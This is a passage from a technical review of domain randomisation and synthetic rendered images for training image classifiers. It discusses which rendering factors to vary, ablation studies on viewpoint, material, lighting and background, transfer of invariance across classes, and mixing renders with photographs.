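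Some factors distinguish the classes, as colour does for ripe and unripe tomatoes, and should stay fixed. In *Task2Sim*, Mishra, Panda and colleagues (2021) trained a network to choose which of eight rendering factors to vary for a given classification task. For a benchmark of bird species, the network kept the colour of the light fixed. The researchers consider this logical because a model that ignored colour would lose information that helps to distinguish birds.

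An aircraft's colour depends mostly on which airline owns it. Yang and colleagues, who used a diffusion generator rather than a renderer, varied colour for aircraft but considered it unsuitable for birds. With five photographs per class, accuracy on aircraft was 58.5% when they varied only pose, 60.3% when they varied pose and background, and 61.1% when they also varied colour. The gain from adding colour is small but in the expected direction.

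When a factor helps determine the label, varying it slightly can be safe even if varying it widely is not. *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) deals with robots that must pick out objects by colour. Its simulator randomises the textures of the table, walls, floor and robot but not those of the objects. It shifts each object's hue, saturation and brightness by a random offset between −φ and φ, on scales from 0 to 1. Two objects can end up with the same hue if φ is at least half the distance between their hues. Orange and yellow are about 0.08 apart, so φ must stay below about 0.04 for hue alone to distinguish an orange block from a yellow one.

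Size can also distinguish one class from another. Several of the parts that Araya-Martinez and colleagues photographed, such as a large and a small steel ball, differ mainly in scale, so rescaling the 3D model would turn one class into the other. Moving the camera can cause similar confusion, because an object's size in the image is proportional to its real size divided by its distance. If the distance varies by a factor of three, a small ball nearby can look exactly like a ball three times as wide further away. The two are hardest to tell apart when the picture shows one ball on a plain surface, with no other parts to give some sense of scale.

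Other changes keep the label but remove the evidence for it. In the gallery study, Bartkowiak and colleagues added motion blur to half the training images, since visitors' photographs are sometimes blurred, and the retrieval score fell by 2.9 points. When they also added compression, sensor noise and loss of resolution, the total fall was 3.8 points. They suggest that the blur destroyed brushwork and other fine details needed to recognise a particular painting. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 148 test photographs. Viewpoint can remove evidence too. At 60 degrees to the side, a painting appears half as wide as from the front, but at 85 degrees only about 9% of its width is left.

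### Setting the range

The range of each factor should be based on the conditions of use. Tobin and colleagues used a real camera that never moved, so they only needed to vary the simulated camera's position within a small box and tilt it by up to 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. Araya-Martinez and colleagues likewise matched the simulated camera's distance and height to those of the real camera. A classifier for phone photographs would need a much wider range of angles.

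Wang, Mu and colleagues, in *A3D* (2022), measured how much a classifier's accuracy suffers when a factor varies too little in its training images. They rendered objects from 40 ShapeNet classes. Their full training set of 200,000 images drew on 48,716 3D models, 563 materials, 480 environments (panoramas that supply both the background and the light) and camera angles up to 90 degrees to either side of a central view. They made twenty more training sets of the same size, each with less variety in one of these factors. They then trained a ResNet-50 on each set and tested it on 20,000 fully varied renders of new 3D models.

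Accuracy was 83.2% with the full range of camera angles, 73.5% with half the range, 61.8% with a quarter and 46.8% with a single angle. If the classifier trained on half the range was 83.2% accurate inside that range, it must have been about 64% accurate outside it, so it could handle some unseen angles, but much less well than the angles it was trained on. Even the full range left out views from behind.

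A range can also be too wide, or contain scenes that could never occur. How much this matters is disputed, because Tobin and colleagues' random checkerboards worked. Strange textures leave an object's shape visible, though, and some other unrealistic settings do not. Very bright light turns whole areas of an image white. Araya-Martinez and colleagues argue that choosing brightness uniformly produces too many such images, so they set it by a formula:

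E = E_max × u^γ

Here E is the total light falling on the scene, E_max is its maximum, and u rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the series of scenes. With γ = 1, a quarter of the scenes receive less than a quarter of the maximum light. With γ = 2, half of the scenes do. Both settings cover the same range, but γ = 2 gives more images with moderate and dim light.

They also simulated gravity so that parts fell onto the surface and came to rest, whereas the simpler method placed them at random positions and angles. Both changes consistently improved detection, as did coloured lights and random materials. Placing objects in physically realistic poses may therefore be worthwhile even when making their surfaces realistic is not.

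### Fixing one factor at a time

Tang and Jia (2023), in *A New Benchmark*, directly compared factors for a classifier. They used ten ShapeNet classes: aeroplane, bicycle, bus, car, knife, motorbike, plant, skateboard, train and truck. For each image, they rendered a 3D model with a random material, light position and camera position, then pasted it over a random background. The camera could circle the object at a distance of 0.8 to 2.4 units.

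Tang and Jia varied every factor in the baseline condition. In each of the other conditions, they fixed or restricted one factor and left the rest random. For every condition, they rendered 120,000 images, 12,000 per class, and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on them for 200,000 updates, without data augmentation. They tested every classifier on the same 60,000 fully randomised renders and on 60,000 renders without backgrounds. Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy.

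| Factor | Training condition | Accuracy on fully randomised renders (%) | Accuracy on renders without backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None restricted | Everything random | 87.6 | 78.6 |
| Scale | Distance 1 | 68.8 | 58.0 |
| | Distance 1.5 | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| | Distance 2 | 77.6 | 70.1 |
| | Mix of the three distances | 87.1 | 77.6 |
| Material | Metal | 79.6 | 68.8 |
| | Plastic | 50.3 | 46.8 |
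| | Fingerprints | 50.4 | 62.3 |
| | Moss | 68.6 | 63.9 |
| Lighting | First fixed position | 86.5 | 76.0 |
| | Second fixed position | 86.6 | 76.8 |
| | Narrow range of distances | 86.9 | 78.8 |
| | Narrow range of heights | 87.1 | 77.4 |
| Viewpoint | First fixed position | 24.6 | 26.6 |
| | Second fixed position | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| | Third fixed position | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| | Fourth fixed position | 33.8 | 33.1 |
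| Background | None | 17.7 | 94.8 |

Fixing the viewpoint lowered accuracy by 54 to 63 points, fixing the material by 8 to 37, fixing the scale by 7 to 19, and restricting the lighting by at most about 1. Training without backgrounds lowered accuracy by 69.95 points.

These numbers measure the cost of missing coverage, because the test images were themselves fully randomised renders. A classifier that had seen objects from one position had to recognise them from every position. They do not measure how much accuracy on photographs would rise if someone added varied viewpoints to a training set, and Tang and Jia did not test the restricted classifiers on photographs. (The classifier trained with everything random was right on only 23% of real photographs.)

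The measured benefit of varying the viewpoint in training depends on the mix of viewpoints in the test images. Suppose one classifier, trained only on front views, is right on 90% of front views and 25% of all others, while another, trained on all angles, is right on 88% of images from any angle. If 10% of the test images are front views, the first scores 31.5%, so varying the viewpoint appears to add 56.5 points. If 95% are front views, as might be true of product photographs, the first scores 86.75%, and the difference between the same two classifiers shrinks to 1.25 points.

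The four fixed viewpoints are all about 1.4 units from the object, so fixing the viewpoint fixed the scale as well as the angle. The fixed scale can explain only a small part of the loss, since the loss was 7 points when the distance was fixed at 1.5 units and the angle varied.

Tang and Jia call the background the most important of the five factors, but they tested it by removing it altogether, whereas they tested the others by fixing a factor at some value or narrowing its range. During training, the classifier therefore never had to separate an object from anything behind it. It scored 94.8% on renders without backgrounds, so it had learned the objects well. Using the same real background in every training image would allow a closer comparison with the fixed viewpoints.

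The effect of fixing the material depends heavily on which material is used. Metal and plastic differ by 29 points, as much as many of the differences between factors. Material therefore matters more than scale when it is fixed to plastic, but not when it is fixed to metal, which does about as much harm as the best fixed distance.

The small effect of lighting may reflect how little the lighting varied, since a factor can matter more when it varies over a wider range. Every scene had a single point of light, and Tang and Jia list changes in its type and hue as future work. ResNet-50 lost much more accuracy under Leinberger's dim and coloured lights.

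Tang and Jia also used one random seed throughout. With 60,000 test images, sampling error is only a few tenths of a point, but the variation between training runs is unknown. That variation is very unlikely to explain the large losses from fixing the viewpoint, but it could easily explain the differences among the lighting conditions, which are all within 0.7 points of each other.

### When the test images are photographs

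In July 2026, Bartkowiak and colleagues ran a similar ablation for their retrieval task, testing on visitors' photographs. They began with five views of each painting in an otherwise fixed gallery, then randomised one more factor at a time. The last column of the table converts their accuracy percentages into numbers of photographs.

| Training images | Retrieval score | Paintings recognised (of 148) |
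|---|---|---|
| Five views, nothing randomised | 73.8 | 111 |
| + textures | 73.9 | 111 |
| + lighting | 74.4 | 112 |
| + glass | 75.3 | 113 |
| + frames | 72.6 | 109 |
| + small camera movements (full version) | 74.4 | 112 |
| Full version, three views | 74.3 | 112 |
| Full version, frontal view only | 68.6 | 104 |
| Studio photographs | 67.2 | 104 |

Five views in an unchanging gallery gave most of the improvement over studio photographs. Varying the textures, lighting and frames as well added little, and each step changed the result by no more than four photographs. Reducing the five views to one removed about four-fifths of the gain in score and all of the gain in plain accuracy.

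Reducing the views also reduced the number of renders from 24,490 to 4,898. The smaller number is probably not the main cause, since three views gave almost the same score as five with 40% fewer images, and a model trained on 12,403 renders drawn from the full set scored 73.5. But neither of those sets was as small as the frontal one. Rendering the frontal view five times, each in a different gallery, would show whether the smaller number was the main cause. The effect is also only eight photographs out of 148, so it is only suggestive.

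Viewpoint mattered much more than lighting in both Tang and Jia's results and the gallery results. Wang and colleagues found something different when they fine-tuned each of their render-trained classifiers on photographs of pets, flowers or birds and tested it on new photographs of the same kind. The table gives the accuracy lost when the renders had only one setting of a factor instead of the full variety. The last column averages the three benchmarks.

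| Factor with a single setting | Points lost on varied renders, before fine-tuning | Points lost on photographs, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 62.8 | 3.6 |
| Camera angle | 36.4 | 0.4 |
| 3D model (one per class) | 36.3 | 0.6 |
| Material | 11.7 | 0.9 |

On renders, the factors ranked in the same order as in Tang and Jia's work: background, viewpoint, then material. On photographs, almost all of the losses disappeared, and only the environment still mattered much. Because an environment supplies both background and light, the experiment can't separate their effects.

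The difference probably comes from the last images used in training. The fine-tuning photographs show animals and flowers from many angles, so they can supply the variation that the renders lacked. Even 4,000 fully varied renders raised the single-angle classifier from 46.8% to 75.1% on the varied test. The gallery model had no such second source, because it was trained only on renders and then tested on photographs taken from oblique angles. Varying a factor seems to matter most when the test images vary it and nothing else in training does. The pet, flower and bird classes were also absent from the renders, so the experiment provides little evidence about renders of the same classes that the photographs show.

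Mishra and colleagues' results also suggest that the choice of factors should depend on the task. They rendered 100,000 images of 237 classes, added one kind of variation after another, and trained a ResNet-50 on each version. They then froze its features and trained a simple classifier on them for each new task. Adding random materials raised accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 35.6% to 44.8% but lowered it on satellite images from 90.2% to 84.5%. Adding random backgrounds after that reduced accuracy on all four tasks they tried, including from 30.8% to 14.6% on sketches. The network that selected factors generally gave each object a single pose, contrary to what Tang and Jia's table would suggest. The rendered classes again differed from those in the final task, so learning to recognise a rendered chair from behind may not have been useful.

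Varying every factor worked poorly when images were scarce. After pretraining on 40,000 renders and fine-tuning on each of eight tasks not used to train the selection network, models averaged 72.6% accuracy when all eight factors varied, 84.0% when a random subset varied, and 87.1% when the network chose the factors. Training on the final task alone, without any renders, gave 76.9%, so renders with every factor varied were worse than none. The disadvantage shrank as the number of images grew, and on the twelve tasks used to train the network, varying everything caught up at about a million renders. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the model eventually having enough examples to cope with variation that the task did not need.

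## How many values and classes must be shown varying

After choosing which factors to vary, a researcher must decide how many values of each to render, on how many objects, and for which classes. Adding classes requires new 3D models, while adding values requires only more rendering. How many new models are needed depends partly on whether a classifier that has seen cars from above becomes better at recognising buses from above.

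### Three tests of learned invariance

The possible pairings of class and background, such as buses in deserts, form a grid with one row for each class and one column for each background. The training images fill some of the cells.

In this grid, a held-out value is an empty column and a held-out combination is a single empty cell. In a third test, almost a whole row is empty because the training images show buses against only one background, while other classes appear against every background.

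The third test is technically a kind of held-out combination, but it is harder because the network must learn from other classes alone that a bus is still a bus when the background changes. In the ordinary version, it can also learn this from images of buses.

Anyone with 3D models for only some classes needs the third test. Suppose a classifier has to recognise 20 kinds of vehicle, but 3D models exist for only 12. Renders can show those 12 from above, but the other eight appear only in photographs, mostly from the side. High accuracy on new overhead views of the 12 is not evidence that the classifier can recognise the other eight from above.

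### How many objects have to vary

Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, rendered about 7 million images to find out how much variation a classifier must be shown. They took 50 objects from each of 54 classes in 3D Warehouse, an online library of 3D models, and varied their position, pose, size, lighting colour and background. Each factor had a canonical value, such as an upright pose, to imitate how photographs usually show objects. About 1.1 million images change one factor at a time, with 101 evenly spaced values for each factor except background, which has 25. Another 3.1 million change two factors, and 2.7 million change all five.

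The eleven pretrained models, all from 2022 or earlier, included vision transformers, convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, and MLP-Mixer, which is neither. Some were pretrained on labelled photographs, some on unlabelled ones, and CLIP on captioned ones. Ibrahim and colleagues either fine-tuned each model on the renders or froze its features and trained only a final linear layer. They then tested it on objects left out of training.

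When every training image was canonical, the fine-tuned models averaged 82.7% accuracy on canonical images of new objects. Accuracy was 50.0 percentage points lower when the test images varied in pose, 22.1 for background, 20.2 for size, 6.4 for position and 3.2 for lighting colour. Architecture made little difference. Models pretrained on the 14 million photographs of ImageNet-21k had smaller drops than those pretrained on the usual 1.2 million.

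The fine-tuned models were more accurate on the varied images than the models with frozen features. They started from 82.7% instead of 72.3%, and their accuracy dropped by an average of 20.4 points instead of 19.8. Ibrahim and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the larger drop that fine-tuning harmed robustness.

The researchers then added variation in two ways. In the easier version, every training object varied in some of its images. This narrowed the gap for every factor, but the gaps for pose and size were still large when half the images were varied. In the harder version, some objects varied and the rest stayed canonical, so the classifier had to apply what it learned from some buses to other buses. The table shows the fine-tuned models' average accuracy (%) on new objects with the factor varying. The 0% column is for models trained only on canonical images.

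| Factor | 0% of objects varied | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 32.7 | 35.5 | 57.5 | 63.8 | 66.9 | 68.7 |
| Size | 62.5 | 43.5 | 64.2 | 70.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
| Background | 60.6 | 48.8 | 67.4 | 73.7 | 77.8 | 79.7 |
| Position | 76.4 | 45.3 | 67.7 | 73.7 | 77.3 | 79.7 |
| Lighting colour | 79.5 | 48.4 | 69.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 | 80.4 |

For every factor except pose, varying 5% of the objects was much worse than varying none. Position accuracy fell from 76.4% to 45.3% and did not recover until somewhere between half and three-quarters of the objects varied. Varying 95% of the objects raised pose accuracy by 36 points over no variation, but raised position accuracy by only about 3 points and lighting colour accuracy by about 1, because the pretrained models already handled position and lighting colour well.

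Ibrahim and colleagues blame overfitting for the damage seen when 5% of objects vary. Part of the cause may be that some objects supply far more images than others. An object shown in varied positions can supply 101 different images, while one shown only in its canonical position supplies one. If training samples every image equally often, the 5% of objects that vary make up 84% of the training images, and the classifier trains mostly on two or three objects per class. Sampling every object equally often would test this explanation.

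Varying more objects also lowered accuracy on canonical images. As the share rose from 5% to 95%, that accuracy fell by 9 to 13 points, depending on the factor. For pose, accuracy on upright objects fell from 86.2% to 72.8%, which accounts for more than a quarter of the apparent closing of the gap. The canonical test seems to have been small, since nearly all its scores are multiples of 1/54, as they would be with one distinct object per class. Still, accuracy fell in 52 of the 55 pairings of model and factor, so the decline is probably real.

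Varying the pose of half the objects was a good compromise. Compared with no variation, it raised accuracy by 31 points on varied poses and lowered it by less than 2 on upright ones. Raising the share from 50% to 95% added 5 more points on varied poses but lowered accuracy on upright ones by another 8. Going to 95% would therefore raise average accuracy only if more than about 63% of the images in use showed unusual poses.

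### Classes never shown varying

In the experiment most relevant to someone with too few 3D models, Ibrahim and colleagues varied one factor for half the objects in 27 randomly chosen classes and kept the other 27 classes canonical. The average gap was 50.0 points with fine-tuning and 45.4 with frozen features.

The study describes this gap as the difference in accuracy between the classes that varied and those that did not. It also compares the gap to the drop in accuracy from canonical to varied images, describing it as more than double the average drop of about 20 points without any variation. That comparison is valid only if the gap is itself a drop from canonical to varied images, which is a different quantity from the difference between classes.

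For four of the five factors, showing some classes varying made the classifier worse at the others, whichever description is right. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a gap of 45.9 points for position means that the unvaried classes scored at most 54.1% when their position changed, compared with 76.4% for models that had seen no variation in any class. The same reasoning gives at most 50.3% against 79.5% for lighting colour, 52.1% against 62.5% for size and 53.8% against 60.6% for background. For pose, the upper limit is 39.8% and models that had seen no variation scored 32.7%, so these figures don't show whether accuracy fell.

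Unvaried classes had noticeably smaller gaps only if they were very similar to a varied class, and the least similar classes had the largest gaps. Similarity was measured by comparing the class names in a language model's word embeddings. A 3D model of a minibus might therefore help with buses where a model of a teapot would not. Classes with similar names can have different shapes, so a measure based on the images might have found more transfer.

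Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, studied a milder version of the problem, in which every class varied but some had very few examples. They used handwritten Japanese characters and not renders. They transformed each image once, by rotating it, changing the brightness of its background, or thickening or thinning the strokes. The largest class had 4,828 training images and the smallest had five. To measure invariance, they compared the probabilities the classifier gave to an image x and to a transformed copy x′:

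Expected divergence = average of Σ P(y | x) × log[P(y | x) / P(y | x′)]

The sum runs over the classes y, and a lower value means more invariance. If the probabilities of two classes change from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.23, even though the classifier gives the same answer. The measure therefore detects changes that would be missed by checking only whether the answers agree.

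Classifiers were much less invariant on small classes for all three transformations, even though each transformation worked the same way on every class. Sampling the small classes more often helped but did not remove the difference, since it repeated the same few images. In a control experiment, every class had the same number of original characters, and the larger classes differed only in having more transformed copies of them. The pattern remained, so its main cause was the amount of variation in each class.

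As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues trained an image generator, without class labels, to reproduce the variation in the whole dataset, then used it to alter images from the small classes. On German traffic signs, this raised mean per-class accuracy from 77.3% to 81.4% with their strongest training method. Accuracy did not improve on iNaturalist, a collection of 8,142 species, perhaps because the generator could not preserve the details that distinguish so many classes. On two other benchmarks, ordinary augmentation did as well or better with two of the three loss functions they tried.

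The generator learned to change lighting, colour and background. Zhou and colleagues did not try to teach it rotation because they knew of no generator of this type that had learned it. A method like theirs could learn lighting changes from the 12 vehicles with 3D models and apply them to the other eight, but it is unlikely to show those eight from above. Diffusion generators have since become better at changing pose, as in Yang and colleagues' 2025 work.

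### Why partial exposure can help or hurt

A classifier that sees variation in only some classes can learn a misleading rule. If 27 classes appear tilted in training and 27 are always upright, it can learn that every tilted object belongs to the first group, which is true of the training images but wrong for any tilted object from the second group.

PUG: Animals, a dataset from *PUG* (2023), gives some evidence about when this matters. It contains 215,040 renders, one for every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera orientations. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 while withholding some backgrounds, textures or sizes from all but C of the animals. With C = 0, the withheld values never appear in training, so the test uses entirely new values. With C = 10, ten animals appear with every value, and the test uses new combinations for the other 60.

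With C = 0, a network trained on 50 backgrounds correctly labelled 80% of images with the 14 backgrounds it had not seen. A network trained on 30 backgrounds was much less accurate on the remaining 34. Some of that drop may come from the smaller training set, since using fewer backgrounds also reduced the number of renders from 168,000 to 100,800, if training used every available image. The task was also fairly easy, because each animal was a single 3D model and the test images showed those same models on new backgrounds.

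How well the network generalized across sizes depended on which size it saw in training. Training on medium-sized animals gave good accuracy on small and large ones, but training only on small animals gave lower accuracy on the other sizes. A single training value may therefore be more useful if it comes from the middle of a range than from the end.

Showing some animals against every background lowered accuracy on the remaining animals. Showing some animals in every texture raised accuracy on the rest, but only when at least ten were shown this way.

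In both experiments, the network could learn the misleading rule that a museum background or a grass texture is evidence for the ten animals shown with it, since no others were. The results may differ because of what the network could learn from the other animals. In the background experiment, it had already seen every animal in dozens of places, so showing ten of them in a few more did little to offset the harm from the misleading rule. In the texture experiment, the other animals kept a single texture, often one that helps identify them, such as a zebra's stripes, so only the ten animals with changing textures gave the network a reason to rely on shape.

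This explanation could be tested in two ways. If it is right, the classifier should often label a zebra in a museum as one of the ten animals that appeared there. Showing ten animals against every background should also help rather than hurt when the other animals appear against only one background.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested the misleading rule directly, using drawings and photographs instead of renders. They trained CLIP models on photographs of every class plus other kinds of picture, then measured their accuracy on sketches of certain classes. The table shows how accuracy (%) depended on which sketches were in the training data.

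| Sketches in training | With photographs only | With photographs and four other styles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 30.1 |
| Some of the classes that the model can choose as answers, but not the tested ones | 19.2 | 28.1 |
| Only classes that are not possible answers | 27.1 | 36.9 |

Training on sketches of some of the classes CLIP could choose from at test gave no benefit, and slightly lowered accuracy in the more varied mixture. Training on sketches of classes that weren't among the choices raised accuracy by about 7 points over training without sketches. This would be expected if CLIP had learned that every sketch shows one of the classes it had seen sketched, because that rule does no harm when those classes can't be chosen. The two sets of sketches came from different collections, so their quality or variety could account for some of the difference.

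Kempf and colleagues' result is more encouraging than the experiment with 27 varied classes, because it suggests that some invariance transfers between classes but that a misleading rule can hide it. Transfer was still incomplete, since training on sketches of the tested classes themselves gave 44.3%, compared with 36.9% for the best alternative.

### More combinations or more images

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, separated the effect of the number of combinations from that of the number of images. They trained networks from scratch to identify both an object's category and its viewpoint. Their rendered dataset, Biased-Cars, shows five car models in city scenes, with the angles between front and side views divided into five 18-degree ranges, giving 25 combinations of model and viewpoint.

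They set aside five combinations for testing, in which each car and each range of angles appeared once. They trained networks on an increasing number of the other 20, always with 3,400 images in total, so more combinations meant fewer images of each. They repeated the experiment with 70,000 photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable and with handwritten digits in different positions and sizes.

In every dataset, training on more combinations substantially raised accuracy on held-out combinations and somewhat lowered it on new images of the combinations used in training. Accuracy on held-out combinations still rose when Madan and colleagues started with the angles closest to the test angles and added increasingly distant ones, so the gain was not only due to larger training sets including closer angles.

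They also compared a network that shared its layers between the two tasks with a separate network for each task. The shared network did as well or slightly better on combinations from training, but the separate networks did much better on held-out combinations. Network size did not explain this, since separate networks with an eighth as many neurons still beat a widened shared network.

The explanation that Madan and colleagues propose concerns individual neurons. A neuron helps to recognise a bus from a new angle if it responds strongly to buses and equally strongly from every angle. Let a be its average activity for the category it responds to most, and b its average activity for the others. They define

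Selectivity S = (a − b) / (a + b)

Invariance I = 1 − (highest − lowest activity for that category across viewpoints)

Specialisation = √(S × I)

A neuron's activity ranges from 0 to 1. If it averages 0.85 for buses and 0.15 for other categories, and varies from 0.7 to 1 for buses as the angle changes, then its selectivity, invariance and specialisation are all 0.7. Specialisation rose as training included more combinations, and it was higher in the separate networks than in the shared one. A shared network has to keep information about the viewpoint to predict it, which makes it harder for its neurons to be invariant to viewpoint. This evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not change specialisation directly and measure the effect on accuracy.

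Every rendered image comes with its camera position recorded, so viewpoint prediction is an easy second task to add. The results for shared and separate networks suggest not adding it to the same network if the goal is to recognise familiar classes from new angles. A classifier that only names the object already matches the separate design.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) supports the conclusion about combinations. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 from scratch to name two properties of each image, such as shape and colour. On held-out combinations, the network did no better than guessing when training covered less than about 10% of the combinations. It reached 60 to 80% accuracy at moderate coverage, and more than 90% on most datasets when coverage was above 75%. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers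 used the test set to choose the best version of each network.

In another experiment, quadrupling the number of images without adding combinations still left accuracy on held-out combinations 60 to 80 points below accuracy on familiar ones. This is an extreme case because each of three shapes appeared in only one colour. Shape and colour therefore gave the same information, and the network could not have learned from any number of images which one determined which label. The experiments that changed the number of combinations are better evidence.

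Two studies find similar patterns in other tasks. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images. With every image encoder tested, training on fewer combinations raised accuracy on familiar combinations and lowered it on new ones. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that the number of distinct combinations mattered more than the number of images for image-generating diffusion models.

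### When a few combinations could be enough

Covering 75% of all combinations is expensive, but Uselis and colleagues prove that far fewer can suffice if the network's features have a simple additive structure. Suppose the features of a bus from above are one set of numbers for "bus" plus another for "above". Then

f(bus, above) = f(bus, front) + f(car, above) − f(car, front)

Moving the camera changes the features of the car and the bus in the same way, so a classifier can learn the change from the car and apply it to the bus. When features behave this way, and the numbers that represent different values are sufficiently independent of one another, a linear classifier needs to see only two combinations per value to classify all the others correctly.

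The combinations also have to link the classes through shared backgrounds. If buses and cars appear only on roads and in cities, and camels and horses only in deserts and on grass, then each class appears with two backgrounds and each background with two classes. But no background appears with both vehicles and animals, so nothing in training prevents the classifier from using a desert as evidence against a bus.

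With the same additive features, a classifier could recognize a new view of even a class it had seen only from the front, by applying the effect of that viewpoint learned from another class. Ibrahim and colleagues' classifiers mostly failed to do this, so either their features were not additive or the final layer didn't use that structure. Uselis and colleagues found that networks trained from scratch developed additive structure only after seeing a large share of the combinations.

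Pretrained models can already recognise some properties in new combinations. Uselis and colleagues used features from CLIP, DINOv2 and two versions of ResNet-50 to estimate the numbers for each value in PUG: Animals from two combinations per value. All four models identified the background in new combinations more than 90% of the time. They were less reliable for some other properties, with CLIP doing best on colour and DINOv2 on shape. All the pretrained models beat the network trained from scratch, but they still improved as training covered more combinations. Starting from a pretrained model therefore reduces the number of combinations needed, but the training data must still be varied.

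### Spending a rendering budget

Suppose a researcher can render at most 9,600 images of 20 kinds of vehicle. The researcher could show each vehicle against eight backgrounds, with 60 images per combination, or against 40 backgrounds, with 12 per combination. Madan and colleagues' results favour 40, and PUG: Animals suggests that even 30 may be too few for a classifier that will be used on images with new backgrounds. Because more variety can lower accuracy on familiar images, the researcher should also check that the classifier still recognises ordinary photographs.

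If every vehicle cannot be rendered against every background, the missing combinations should be spread out so that each vehicle still appears against many backgrounds and each background with many vehicles. The variation should also cover many objects within each class. Twenty buses from five angles each are probably better than one bus from 100 angles, because classifiers did badly when only 5% of the objects varied.

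If only 12 of the 20 vehicles have 3D models, obtaining models for the other eight is worth more than adding variation to the 12. Adding backgrounds for the 12 is quick, since 9,600 renders take less than three hours on one graphics processor, but it does little to help the classifier recognize the other eight and may make it worse at recognizing them. If the researcher can obtain only a few new 3D models, the best choices are probably the vehicles that look least like any of the 12.

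If a vehicle has no 3D model, photographs of it from above would help break the link between overhead views and the 12 rendered classes. Another option is to render objects outside the 20 classes, give them their own labels during training, and remove those labels from the possible answers afterwards. This might teach the classifier to handle overhead views without associating them with particular vehicles, but Kempf and colleagues tested the idea only on sketches.

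Whichever option the researcher chooses, they should test separately on overhead photographs of the eight vehicles, comparing classifiers trained with and without the renders. If accuracy is lower with the renders and most of the new errors assign the vehicles to the 12 rendered classes, the classifier has probably learned the misleading rule. It may then be better to leave out the overhead renders until the eight vehicles can also be shown from above.

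## Mixing rendered images with photographs and training for invariance

A researcher who has rendered buses from every side still has to decide when in training to use the rendered images, how many photographs to mix with them, and whether to train the classifier only for correct labels or for invariance as well.

### When to show the renders

In joint training, every batch (the small group of images used for each update) contains both renders and photographs. In pretraining, the classifier learns from renders first and then from photographs alone. Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on many photographs, such as ResNet-50 or CLIP, and trains it further on renders, with or without photographs mixed in.

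A network trained first on one kind of image and then on the other can forget what it learned from the first. Each update changes the weights to reduce the error on the current batch, without protecting what the network learned from earlier batches. The network can lose the invariance it learned from renders if photographs come second, or accuracy on photographs if renders come second.

Forgetting may have contributed to two results described earlier. Varying the camera angle in Wang and colleagues' renders brought almost no benefit after fine-tuning on photographs, and Ibrahim and colleagues' models became less accurate on upright objects as more of the training objects varied in pose.

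Mixing photographs into the batches limits forgetting, because the photographs keep contributing to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. If a share r of each batch consists of renders, the average loss is

L = (1 − r) × L_photo + r × L_render

A small r, the fraction of training samples that are renders, helps preserve accuracy on photographs, but the network learns less from the renders. The value of r depends on both the number of images of each kind and how the software samples them. With 100,000 photographs and 900,000 renders, sampling every image equally often gives r = 0.9. Setting r to 0.5 means showing each photograph nine times as often as each render, which increases the risk that the network memorises the photographs.

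### What mixtures have achieved

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal parts ImageNet training photographs and images made with Stable Diffusion instead of a renderer. They also used the generated images to test classifiers, which was their original purpose. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, they trained small add-ons to Stable Diffusion that introduce a change gradually, for example from light to heavy snow. Eight of the fourteen changes were styles, such as cartoon, tattoo and pencil sketch, and six were weather conditions or airborne dust.

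Accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of artworks and cartoons, rose from 27.34% to 37.57%. Accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 80.15% to 78.11%. Dünkel and colleagues describe this as no significant decline, but chance in the choice of test photographs is unlikely to explain it. If exactly one of the two models is right on 15% of photographs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.2 points for ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, or about 0.5 points if the test covered just the 100 classes. At these accuracies, the fine-tuned model is more accurate overall if more than about one image in six resembles those in ImageNet-R.

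The experiment did not include a ResNet-50 fine-tuned for just as long on ImageNet photographs alone, so the two-point loss may come from the extra training rather than the generated images. The gain is mostly evidence about the factors that were varied, since the eight styles imitate those in ImageNet-R. It provides little evidence about photographs taken from unusual angles.

Smutny and Jones (2025), in *The Effects of using created Synthetic images in Computer Vision training*, tried many mixtures of photographs and renders. They used Unreal Engine to render cats, dogs and metal welds under varied cameras and lights. They trained two networks, the large VGG16 and the much smaller MobileNetV3-small, to distinguish cats from dogs or sound welds from defective ones. They tested the networks only on photographs, 2,000 of cats and dogs and 400 of welds. The last column of the table gives the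 highest accuracy (%) they reached by adding renders to a fixed number of photographs.

| Task | Network | Renders only | Photographs only | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | VGG16 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 96.7 |
| | MobileNetV3-small | 64.1 | 91.9 | 91.8 |
| Welds | VGG16 | 61.4 | 82.1 | 86.8 |
| | MobileNetV3-small | 40.2 | 83.9 | 84.2 |

Renders alone were mostly a poor substitute for photographs. About 70% of the welds were defective, so if the test set had the same proportion, a classifier that always answered "defective" would have beaten both networks trained on rendered welds. The exception was VGG16 on cats and dogs, which scored 96.4% whether it was trained on renders or photographs. VGG16 may have already learned features that separate cats from dogs in earlier training, or one of the two figures may be a copying error.

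Adding renders to the photographs clearly helped in only one of four cases, VGG16 on welds. That gain of 4.7 points is somewhat inflated, because the mixture was chosen from many by its results on the test photographs. The best mixtures in the four cases contained 2, 5, 83 and 1 renders per 100 photographs, so the results don't support a general rule for the ratio.

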